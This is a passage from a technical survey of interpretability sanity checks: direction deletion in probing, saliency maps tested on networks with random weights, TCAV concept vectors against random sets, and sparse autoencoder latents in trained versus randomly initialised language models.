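Concept Energy had its first clear peak before selectivity rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. These counts fall to 8 and 7 if one uses the highest peak instead, and to 4 in each model if one uses the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated. The finding that the loss "works on" a property before a probe can find it is therefore suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues also say that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept, because it measures sensitivity and they did not intervene.

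Testing whether a model uses a property requires removing the property and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) did this by training a linear probe, deleting the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeating with new probes until no linear probe could find the property. How accurately a probe could find a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened the model's predictions.

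*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting only the one direction found by the first probe doesn't reveal whether a model needs a property. Many later studies used this test, concluding that the model needed the property if its accuracy dropped and didn't need it otherwise. Suppose a model stores a property $y$ twice, so that the activation is $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model reads the first copy, and doesn't change if it reads the second. The property is still available in both cases, so neither result shows what the model would do without it.

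Jiang checked this on small networks of several designs that had learned artificial tasks. One task was parity, which requires tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. The test requires one extra probe, and any study that deletes a direction could include it.

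Repeated deletion reduced accuracy far more than single deletion. On parity and a similar task that involves combining permutations, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that the networks did not use the property. Removing up to 100 of the 128 directions, chosen by repeated probing, reduced accuracy above chance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and design. The number of directions removed does not by itself explain this loss, because removing equally many random directions caused a reduction of at most 3.9%.

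The comparison with random deletions matters because its results aren't always this clear. When networks tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting 100 random directions lowered performance by between 31% and 64%, so Jiang compared the networks after 32 deletions instead. Complete deletion is also difficult in larger models. In two pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters, each with 768 directions per layer, deleting 256 directions was usually not enough to reduce a new probe's accuracy to chance. Even so, the models lost 89% and 71% of their accuracy above chance on parity. Complete deletion would presumably be even harder in models with thousands of directions per layer.

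Repeated deletion also removes only the information that a linear probe can read. In one of Jiang's parity runs, after 23 directions were deleted, a new probe scored 51.4%, about chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It presumably kept the answer in a form that linear probes can't detect.

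## Image explanations tested on networks with random weights

A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that is meant to show how much each pixel mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produce almost the same map when the network's weights are random. With those methods, if a network labels a photograph "junco" and the map highlights the bird, the map is not good evidence that the network recognised the bird.

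### From a gradient to a picture

An image classifier gives every class a score. If $S(x)$ is the score of one class for the picture $x$, the simplest saliency map is the gradient

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient measures how fast the class score would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training networks, computes it for each pixel by starting from the class score and working back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's rate of change.

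Gradient maps tend to look grainy. They can also miss important features, because once a feature has raised the score as far as it can, small changes to its pixels don't affect the score. Researchers have proposed many variants to fix these problems. Some change what happens at the network's ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

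Adebayo and colleagues first replaced the weights in the layer nearest a trained network's output with random numbers and redrew the maps. They then did the same with the next layer down, and so on until every layer was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

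The study compared maps using the rank correlation between their pixel values, with and without the signs of the values. For the ImageNet photographs, it also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of local edges.

| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | As above | Changes |
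| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their average gradients | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank picture and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU | Hardly changes |
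| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | Hardly changes |

Adebayo and colleagues counted the first two methods as passing and the last two as failing. But Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

Their most worrying example is a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map for one X-ray shows the bones crisply, but a map from the same network with every weight random is virtually indistinguishable from it.

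In the other check, Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks on shuffled labels until they gave the shuffled label for over 95% of the training pictures, which they could do only by memorising. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient maps differed a lot from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the networks had not learned to recognise digits.

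### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. To explain this, they analysed a single-layer network that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up.

A one-dimensional version is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the filter computes three times the pixel on the left, minus the pixel itself, minus the pixel on the right. Here is what it does to a row of pixels that jumps from dark to light, assuming that the row continues unchanged at both ends:

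| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLUs set the two negative responses next to the edge to zero. Each pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on, so it is the same throughout the flat regions and changes around the edge. The filter is untrained, and different weights would change the gradient's values, but it would still be constant wherever the picture is flat. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

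A theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture, even when the network's weights are random. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that many methods that modify backpropagation produce maps that hardly depend on the class being explained. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, as showing the input information that the network uses rather than scoring each pixel's importance.

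### Objections to the similarity measures

The first reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), defended integrated gradients against an earlier version of the paper that had ignored the signs of the values. It pointed out that nearly 80% of an MNIST image is black, and that integrated gradients assign zero to any pixel that matches the black baseline image. The maps from any two networks are therefore identical at most pixels. Two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their entries.

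When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying a digit by two sets of random numbers and comparing the results. When they kept the signs of the map values, the correlation fell to zero. So integrated gradients do respond to the weights, although someone looking at the map would mostly see the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They added that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

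The opposite error is also possible, because noise does very well on the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If one of the maps is noise, the covariance is about zero and so the factor is small, which counts as a good result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to being grainy.

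Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove this advantage by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the picture. The gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise removed by averaging explains little of the difference between methods.

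Their second revision drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

$e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the maps before and after the weights are randomised, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of a map's values. None of the ten methods tested came out best across all the tasks. The measure $q$ has its own weakness, because a histogram ignores where the values are. If randomising the weights only moved a bright patch from the dog to the lamp, $q$ would be zero.

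### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two tests of saliency maps. One is the randomisation test. The other covers the regions a map ranks highest, one after another, and measures how quickly the class score falls. When they ran this second test, replacing the original patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it is the one that fails the randomisation test.

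They argue that a faithful map should often change little when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large, and random weights give that group a positive total effect on a unit. By their theorem, the probability that the other group's effect exceeds it is at most about 3%.

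Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet, a common network that has them, the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so an explanation map that changed completely would have been misleading.

This is a good argument against ranking methods by how fast their maps change. It isn't a reason to trust the X-ray map, because every weight in that network was random. The covering test isn't decisive either, because an edge detector might do well on it. Blurring the edges removes much of what makes an object recognisable.

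### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the similarity between trained and random networks' maps to the images used in the tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight that digit, and a random network's map may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. ImageNet photographs, with one object near the middle, could have the same problem.

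In causal terms, the task affects both the trained network and the pictures used to test it, which confounds the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x),$$

where $S(x; M_t)$ is now the saliency map for picture $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map from a random network. The original test includes only the standard task.

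They then built tasks where the right map differs from the obvious one. One task placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from a fixed group of classes that included espresso. After training, the maps from guided backpropagation and from the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. With random weights, the maps from both methods highlighted both pictures.

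So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, and calling it independent of the model is too strong. However, the new test is much easier to pass, since one suitable task is enough to make $\Lambda$ differ from zero. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods, and they judged the maps by eye. A doctor looking at an X-ray has only the natural task, where the maps from trained and random networks may still match.

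### What a pass and a fail show

If an explanation map stays the same after every weight in the network is randomised, it gives no information about what that network learned in training, at least for that image. The method may still work in other cases. If only the top layers were randomised, similar maps may not indicate a problem with the method. A high similarity score may also result from how similarity is measured.

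Passing the test shows that the map depends on the weights in some way. Noise also passes, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the weight and label checks necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to judge whether randomisation had an effect. Repeating the test on many random networks, as the Dead Salmons paper does, would make that judgement more reliable.

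### Vision transformers

Recent papers apply the same check to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Most use the check to support a new method. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomising the attention layers from the top down destroyed the new method's maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found large changes in the maps from a transformer designed to be interpretable.

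*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a clear fail, but the ranking of patches had become negatively correlated with the original ranking. The top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, a map with 0.8 on its left half and 1.2 on its right has a cosine of 0.92 with its own mirror image.

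An explanation map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is weak evidence that the map ignores what the network learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduced a method that produces such maps and compared the results for trained networks and networks with fully random weights on 100 ImageNet pictures. The average correlation between the two sets of maps was only 0.28, and the regions they selected barely overlapped.

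Weight-randomisation tests seem to be rare for vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), for example, explains one such model, CLIP, and evaluates the explanation maps by deleting and inserting pixels or words.

### Concept vectors tested against random pictures

Even a perfect saliency map shows only where the network responded. If the stripes of a zebra light up, the network might be using the stripes, the colours or the outline of the body. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that asks about a human concept directly, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For stripes and zebras, it works like this:

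1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A few dozen can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate whether a small step along $v$ would raise the zebra score.
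5. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would.

If $h$ is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activation $a$, step 4 checks whether $\nabla h(a) \cdot v$ is positive. TCAV therefore combines a probe with a test of the network's sensitivity.

A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. A vector from two random sets means nothing but can still get a high score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures in step 1. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Researchers can also fit vectors to pairs of random sets and use their average score as the comparison.

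With 500 runs, however, even a small difference is statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes easily. The test also uses the same trained network in every run, so it checks the choice of pictures but doesn't show what training contributed.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained the networks on pictures with captions written on them, using some wrong captions, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. TCAV scores for the image and the caption closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for the same kind of networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when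 they were right.

### When a concept vector means something else

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined whether concept vectors mean what their labels say. They began with consistency across layers. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if adding either has the same effect:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every activation } a.$$

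They proved that this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly at intervals of $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a real network. For the concept "striped" in a ResNet, the vectors from two layers were closer to consistent than random vectors were, but they still had different effects.

Different layers of a network usually agree on whether a concept appears to help or hurt a class. Nicolson and colleagues scored this agreement from 0, when the layers are evenly split, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.87 for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A researcher who tests only one layer could therefore report the opposite of what another layer would have shown.

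Entanglement, where one concept's vector also represents another concept, is harder to notice. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network on a version in which only triangles were red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV correctly gave high scores to "striped" and "triangle", but it also gave a high score to "red". When colours and shapes were independent in the training data, "red" no longer had a high score.

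They concluded that the score for "red" was misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and so probably wasn't using colour. But everything red in that training set was a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. Showing the network red striped squares would be a better test.

Concept vectors can give plausible results even when their classifiers are inaccurate. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, then trained classifiers to find vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. The classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate with random pictures as negative examples, and 60% to 75% accurate with pictures labelled as lacking the feature. Many TCAV scores were still consistent across layers, and irregular features counted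 towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

But with the second set of negatives, the vector for irregular blood vessels was the one most similar to the vector for regular blood vessels. Both used the same negative examples, so they may have mostly encoded whether such vessels were present at all. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a way to interpret a model's neurons, treats random-set tests as a minimum requirement and also calls for reporting how much the interpretation depends on the particular examples.

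## Sparse autoencoder features in trained and random language models

To find a concept vector, a researcher must first choose a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require this. It breaks a language model's activations into tens of thousands of latents, and another language model then writes a description of each one, such as "words for going back or returning". Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and in many cases the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. A description that fits a latent well therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned the concept.

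### How an SAE learns its dictionary

For an activation $x$, a basic SAE computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The encoder, on the left, decides how active each latent is. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents, which are the columns of $W_D$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

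The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity of the latents, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The columns of $W_D$ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

Suppose an activation is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The SAE needs both latents to reconstruct it, each with an activity of 3, so the penalty is $6\lambda$. If the dictionary also contained the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the SAE could reconstruct the activation using one latent with an activity of about 4.24, and the penalty would be only $4.24\lambda$. So if (3, 3) comes up often, the SAE lowers its loss by giving it a latent of its own.

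Researchers hope that the patterns that SAE latents represent are features the language model itself uses. This hope is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, as long as only a few are active at once. But the SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations compactly, and its formula doesn't account for what the language model does with them.

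The penalty can also distort the latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe one such distortion, feature absorption, in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. If every pig is a mammal, an SAE incurs a smaller penalty by having one latent for pigs and another for "mammals except pigs" than by activating both "pig" and "mammal" whenever a pig appears. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may therefore activate on 95% of such words and fail to activate on an arbitrary 5%.

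Newer designs mostly change how the SAE limits the number of active latents. TopK keeps the $k$ most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns the thresholds above which latents become active, and Matryoshka SAEs learn coarse and fine features in a hierarchy.

### How a language model describes and scores latents

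Tens of thousands of latents are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran their SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages with the activating tokens marked and asked for a description. One latent responded to phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama described it as responding to words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

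A language model then has to use the description to predict where the latent is active on other text. There are several ways to set this test:

- In simulation, the model predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- In detection, it sees whole passages and says which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places.

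Simulation takes a lot of compute, and of the methods that take less, fuzzing gives results that correlate best with it. Paulo and colleagues warn that a description can do well on fuzzing by naming the right tokens, even if it misses the contexts in which they matter. Such a description tends to do worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

All three tests measure whether a description predicts a latent's activity. A latent that responds only to the word "return" could get a perfect score, but it would show only that the network can tell "return" from other words.

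### Readable latents from random transformers

Heap and colleagues used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on four variants of the models and on a control that received noise:

| Variant | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
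| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, apart from the output matrix |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector every time a token appears | Trained |

The re-randomised models used random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. The step 0 model is also random, but its weights have the scale that Pythia started with. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions and could use 32 at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

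For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random variants overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection scores were also similar for trained and random models. The gap between trained and random variants was wider in the smallest models, where the random variants did relatively badly. On most reconstruction measures, the random variants were also closer to the trained model than to the control.

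Descriptions fit the fully random models but fail on the control, which suggests that much of the score depends on the network giving each token the same vector every time it appears. The random models do this for "return" even though they have learned nothing about language. The control's weights are all trained, but "return" gets a different vector each time, so no latent can learn to respond to it.

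Heap and colleagues had expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, so they also measured how far each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Take the passages where a latent is most active, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activity that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that responds only to "return" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to "return", "back", "retreat" and "regression" has 2 bits.

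The models did differ in entropy. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combined different words into broader concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few. The trained and random models therefore had similar scores for partly different reasons.

Entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction, though. The noise control had high entropy at every layer because its latents were unrelated to particular tokens, and a latent that responded equally to "return", "purple", "seven" and "of" would also have an entropy of 2 bits. High entropy is evidence of abstraction only if a short description also predicts the latent's activity. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary. They object to treating a high average score as proof that an SAE has found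 something the model learned, but they do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

### Why random weights keep the text readable

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that text already has the structure that SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Let $z$ be a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and suppose the network's input packs them into fewer dimensions:

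$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The features in $z$ are unchanged, and therefore just as sparse, but their directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of the columns of $D$. We can train an SAE on $Wx$ to find the new directions, just as we could train one on $x$ to find the old ones.

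The input to a language model fits this description well. At each position, only one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands is present, and the embedding matrix gives each token its direction. Many concepts are also rare. Heap and colleagues give the example of "serendipitous", which applies to very little text.

A real network also has nonlinear steps, which the equation leaves out. To see what these do, Heap and colleagues packed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network. The three features still formed separate arms in a plot of the outputs, with fewer points between the arms than before.

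That result points to the other hypothesis, that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made from sparse features and on Gaussian noise, which has none. The SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise equally well. After both datasets passed through a random two-layer network, this difference nearly disappeared, and both outputs looked fairly sparse. GloVe word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

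Either hypothesis could explain the results, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a random transformer. The noise control suggests that the second hypothesis can't fully explain the auto-interpretability scores, because if sparse activity were unrelated to the text, the describing model would find no pattern in the text to describe.

### Tests that separate trained from random models

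Other comparisons favour trained models. Heap and colleagues report that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained network from a random one in Anthropic's 2023 work, which applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer. This fits their own finding that the gap is widest in small models, so the result of a check on a small model may not hold for a large one.

Similarly, an earlier study by Karvonen and other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think board games differ from language because useful concepts in chess need not be rare. A knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, may come up often, and no single token stands for it. If that is right, chess is a better test of what training adds, because a latent can't match the concept just by responding to one token.

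Karvonen and colleagues revisited the question for language models in *SAEBench*, partly in response to Heap and colleagues. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of two versions of Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one at step 0, before any training. They then compared the SAEs on several tests.

The trained model's descriptions scored only slightly higher, which largely agrees with Heap and colleagues. The clearest differences came from tests with labelled concepts. In sparse probing, a classifier predicts a label, such as an author's profession, a news topic or a programming language, from one or a few latents. Classifiers did much better with latents from the trained model's SAEs than with latents from the random model's. For the random model, they did about as well with SAE latents as with the same number of raw activation values, or worse, so the dictionary had added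 little.

Trained models also did better on a test that involves removing a misleading cue. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then switch off the SAE latents most related to gender. If the classifier gets better at recognising female professors and male nurses, the SAE has represented gender and profession in separate latents.

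These differences are partly due to the language models rather than the SAEs. A probe given the full activation was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The 84% shows how well a probe can do on tasks like these using the words of a text. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that they designed their tests to compare SAEs on the same model. The random model scored higher on one test, which switches off the latents for one class and checks that probes for the other classes still work. They do not consider this important, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

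### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's success depends on its own training. They randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model fully trained. If an SAE still scores well under these conditions, high scores are weak evidence that it has found the right concepts, but this would not show that the language model lacks concepts.

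They began with artificial data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

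When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data from a small part of the true dictionary.

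This is a serious problem for using good reconstruction as evidence of the right features. However, the data is artificial, and its features are independent of each other, unlike those of real text. TopK's advantage also didn't appear in a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one.

For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. They compared a fully trained SAE with three others:

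- The frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction that never changes, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
- The frozen encoder uses random weights to decide which inputs activate each latent, and only the thresholds and the directions learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

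The best partly random SAEs scored close to trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the city's language.

No single partly random SAE achieved all of these scores. The 0.69 belongs to a frozen decoder and the 0.73 to a soft-frozen one. These are the results for BatchTopK:

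| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but falls well behind on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder does better on probing but poorly on editing, where it scores 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would presumably score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. If so, the frozen decoder is only slightly better than making no edit.

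Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training an SAE clearly helps, but less than most people would have guessed.

How random the baselines are also matters. The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still have a trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is the harder test. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90 and guessing would give 0.5. Interpretability scores do seem to distinguish a trained SAE from a baseline whose activation patterns are random.

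Latents in the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder could still align substantially with real features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that this SAE can't be finding the true features, because they calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and also have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02.

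One of their follow-up experiments weakens this objection. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, the largest possible alignment with such a feature fell to about 0.31, but causal editing scores dropped only from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64.

The size of the dictionary probably explains part of these results. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates the labelled examples, and among 73,728 latents some will separate them well by chance. Causal editing also learns which latents to change from examples (7,000 in *SAEBench*). A large random dictionary can therefore perform well with a good method for choosing latents if the activations already contain the information, as Gemma's do.

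Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, but say their results are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three partly random versions alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

### Comparisons with supervised methods

A random dictionary is a weak baseline for an SAE. If a researcher already has labelled examples of a concept, the natural comparison is a method that learns directly from the labels.

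Korznikov and colleagues cite three groups that made this comparison in 2025, all with disappointing results for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers built on SAE latents in conditions where a dictionary of concepts should help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. These classifiers beat ordinary probes on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts in them, simple baselines beat SAEs at both tasks, and prompting was the best steering method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE-based probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and then gave SAE research a lower priority.

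*SAEBench* includes similar evidence. On causal editing, a supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' table. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. For single-latent probing on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they report a score of 0.65 from raw activation values. The trained SAE scored higher, at 0.72, and the frozen decoder slightly higher, at 0.69, but the frozen encoder scored 0.64.

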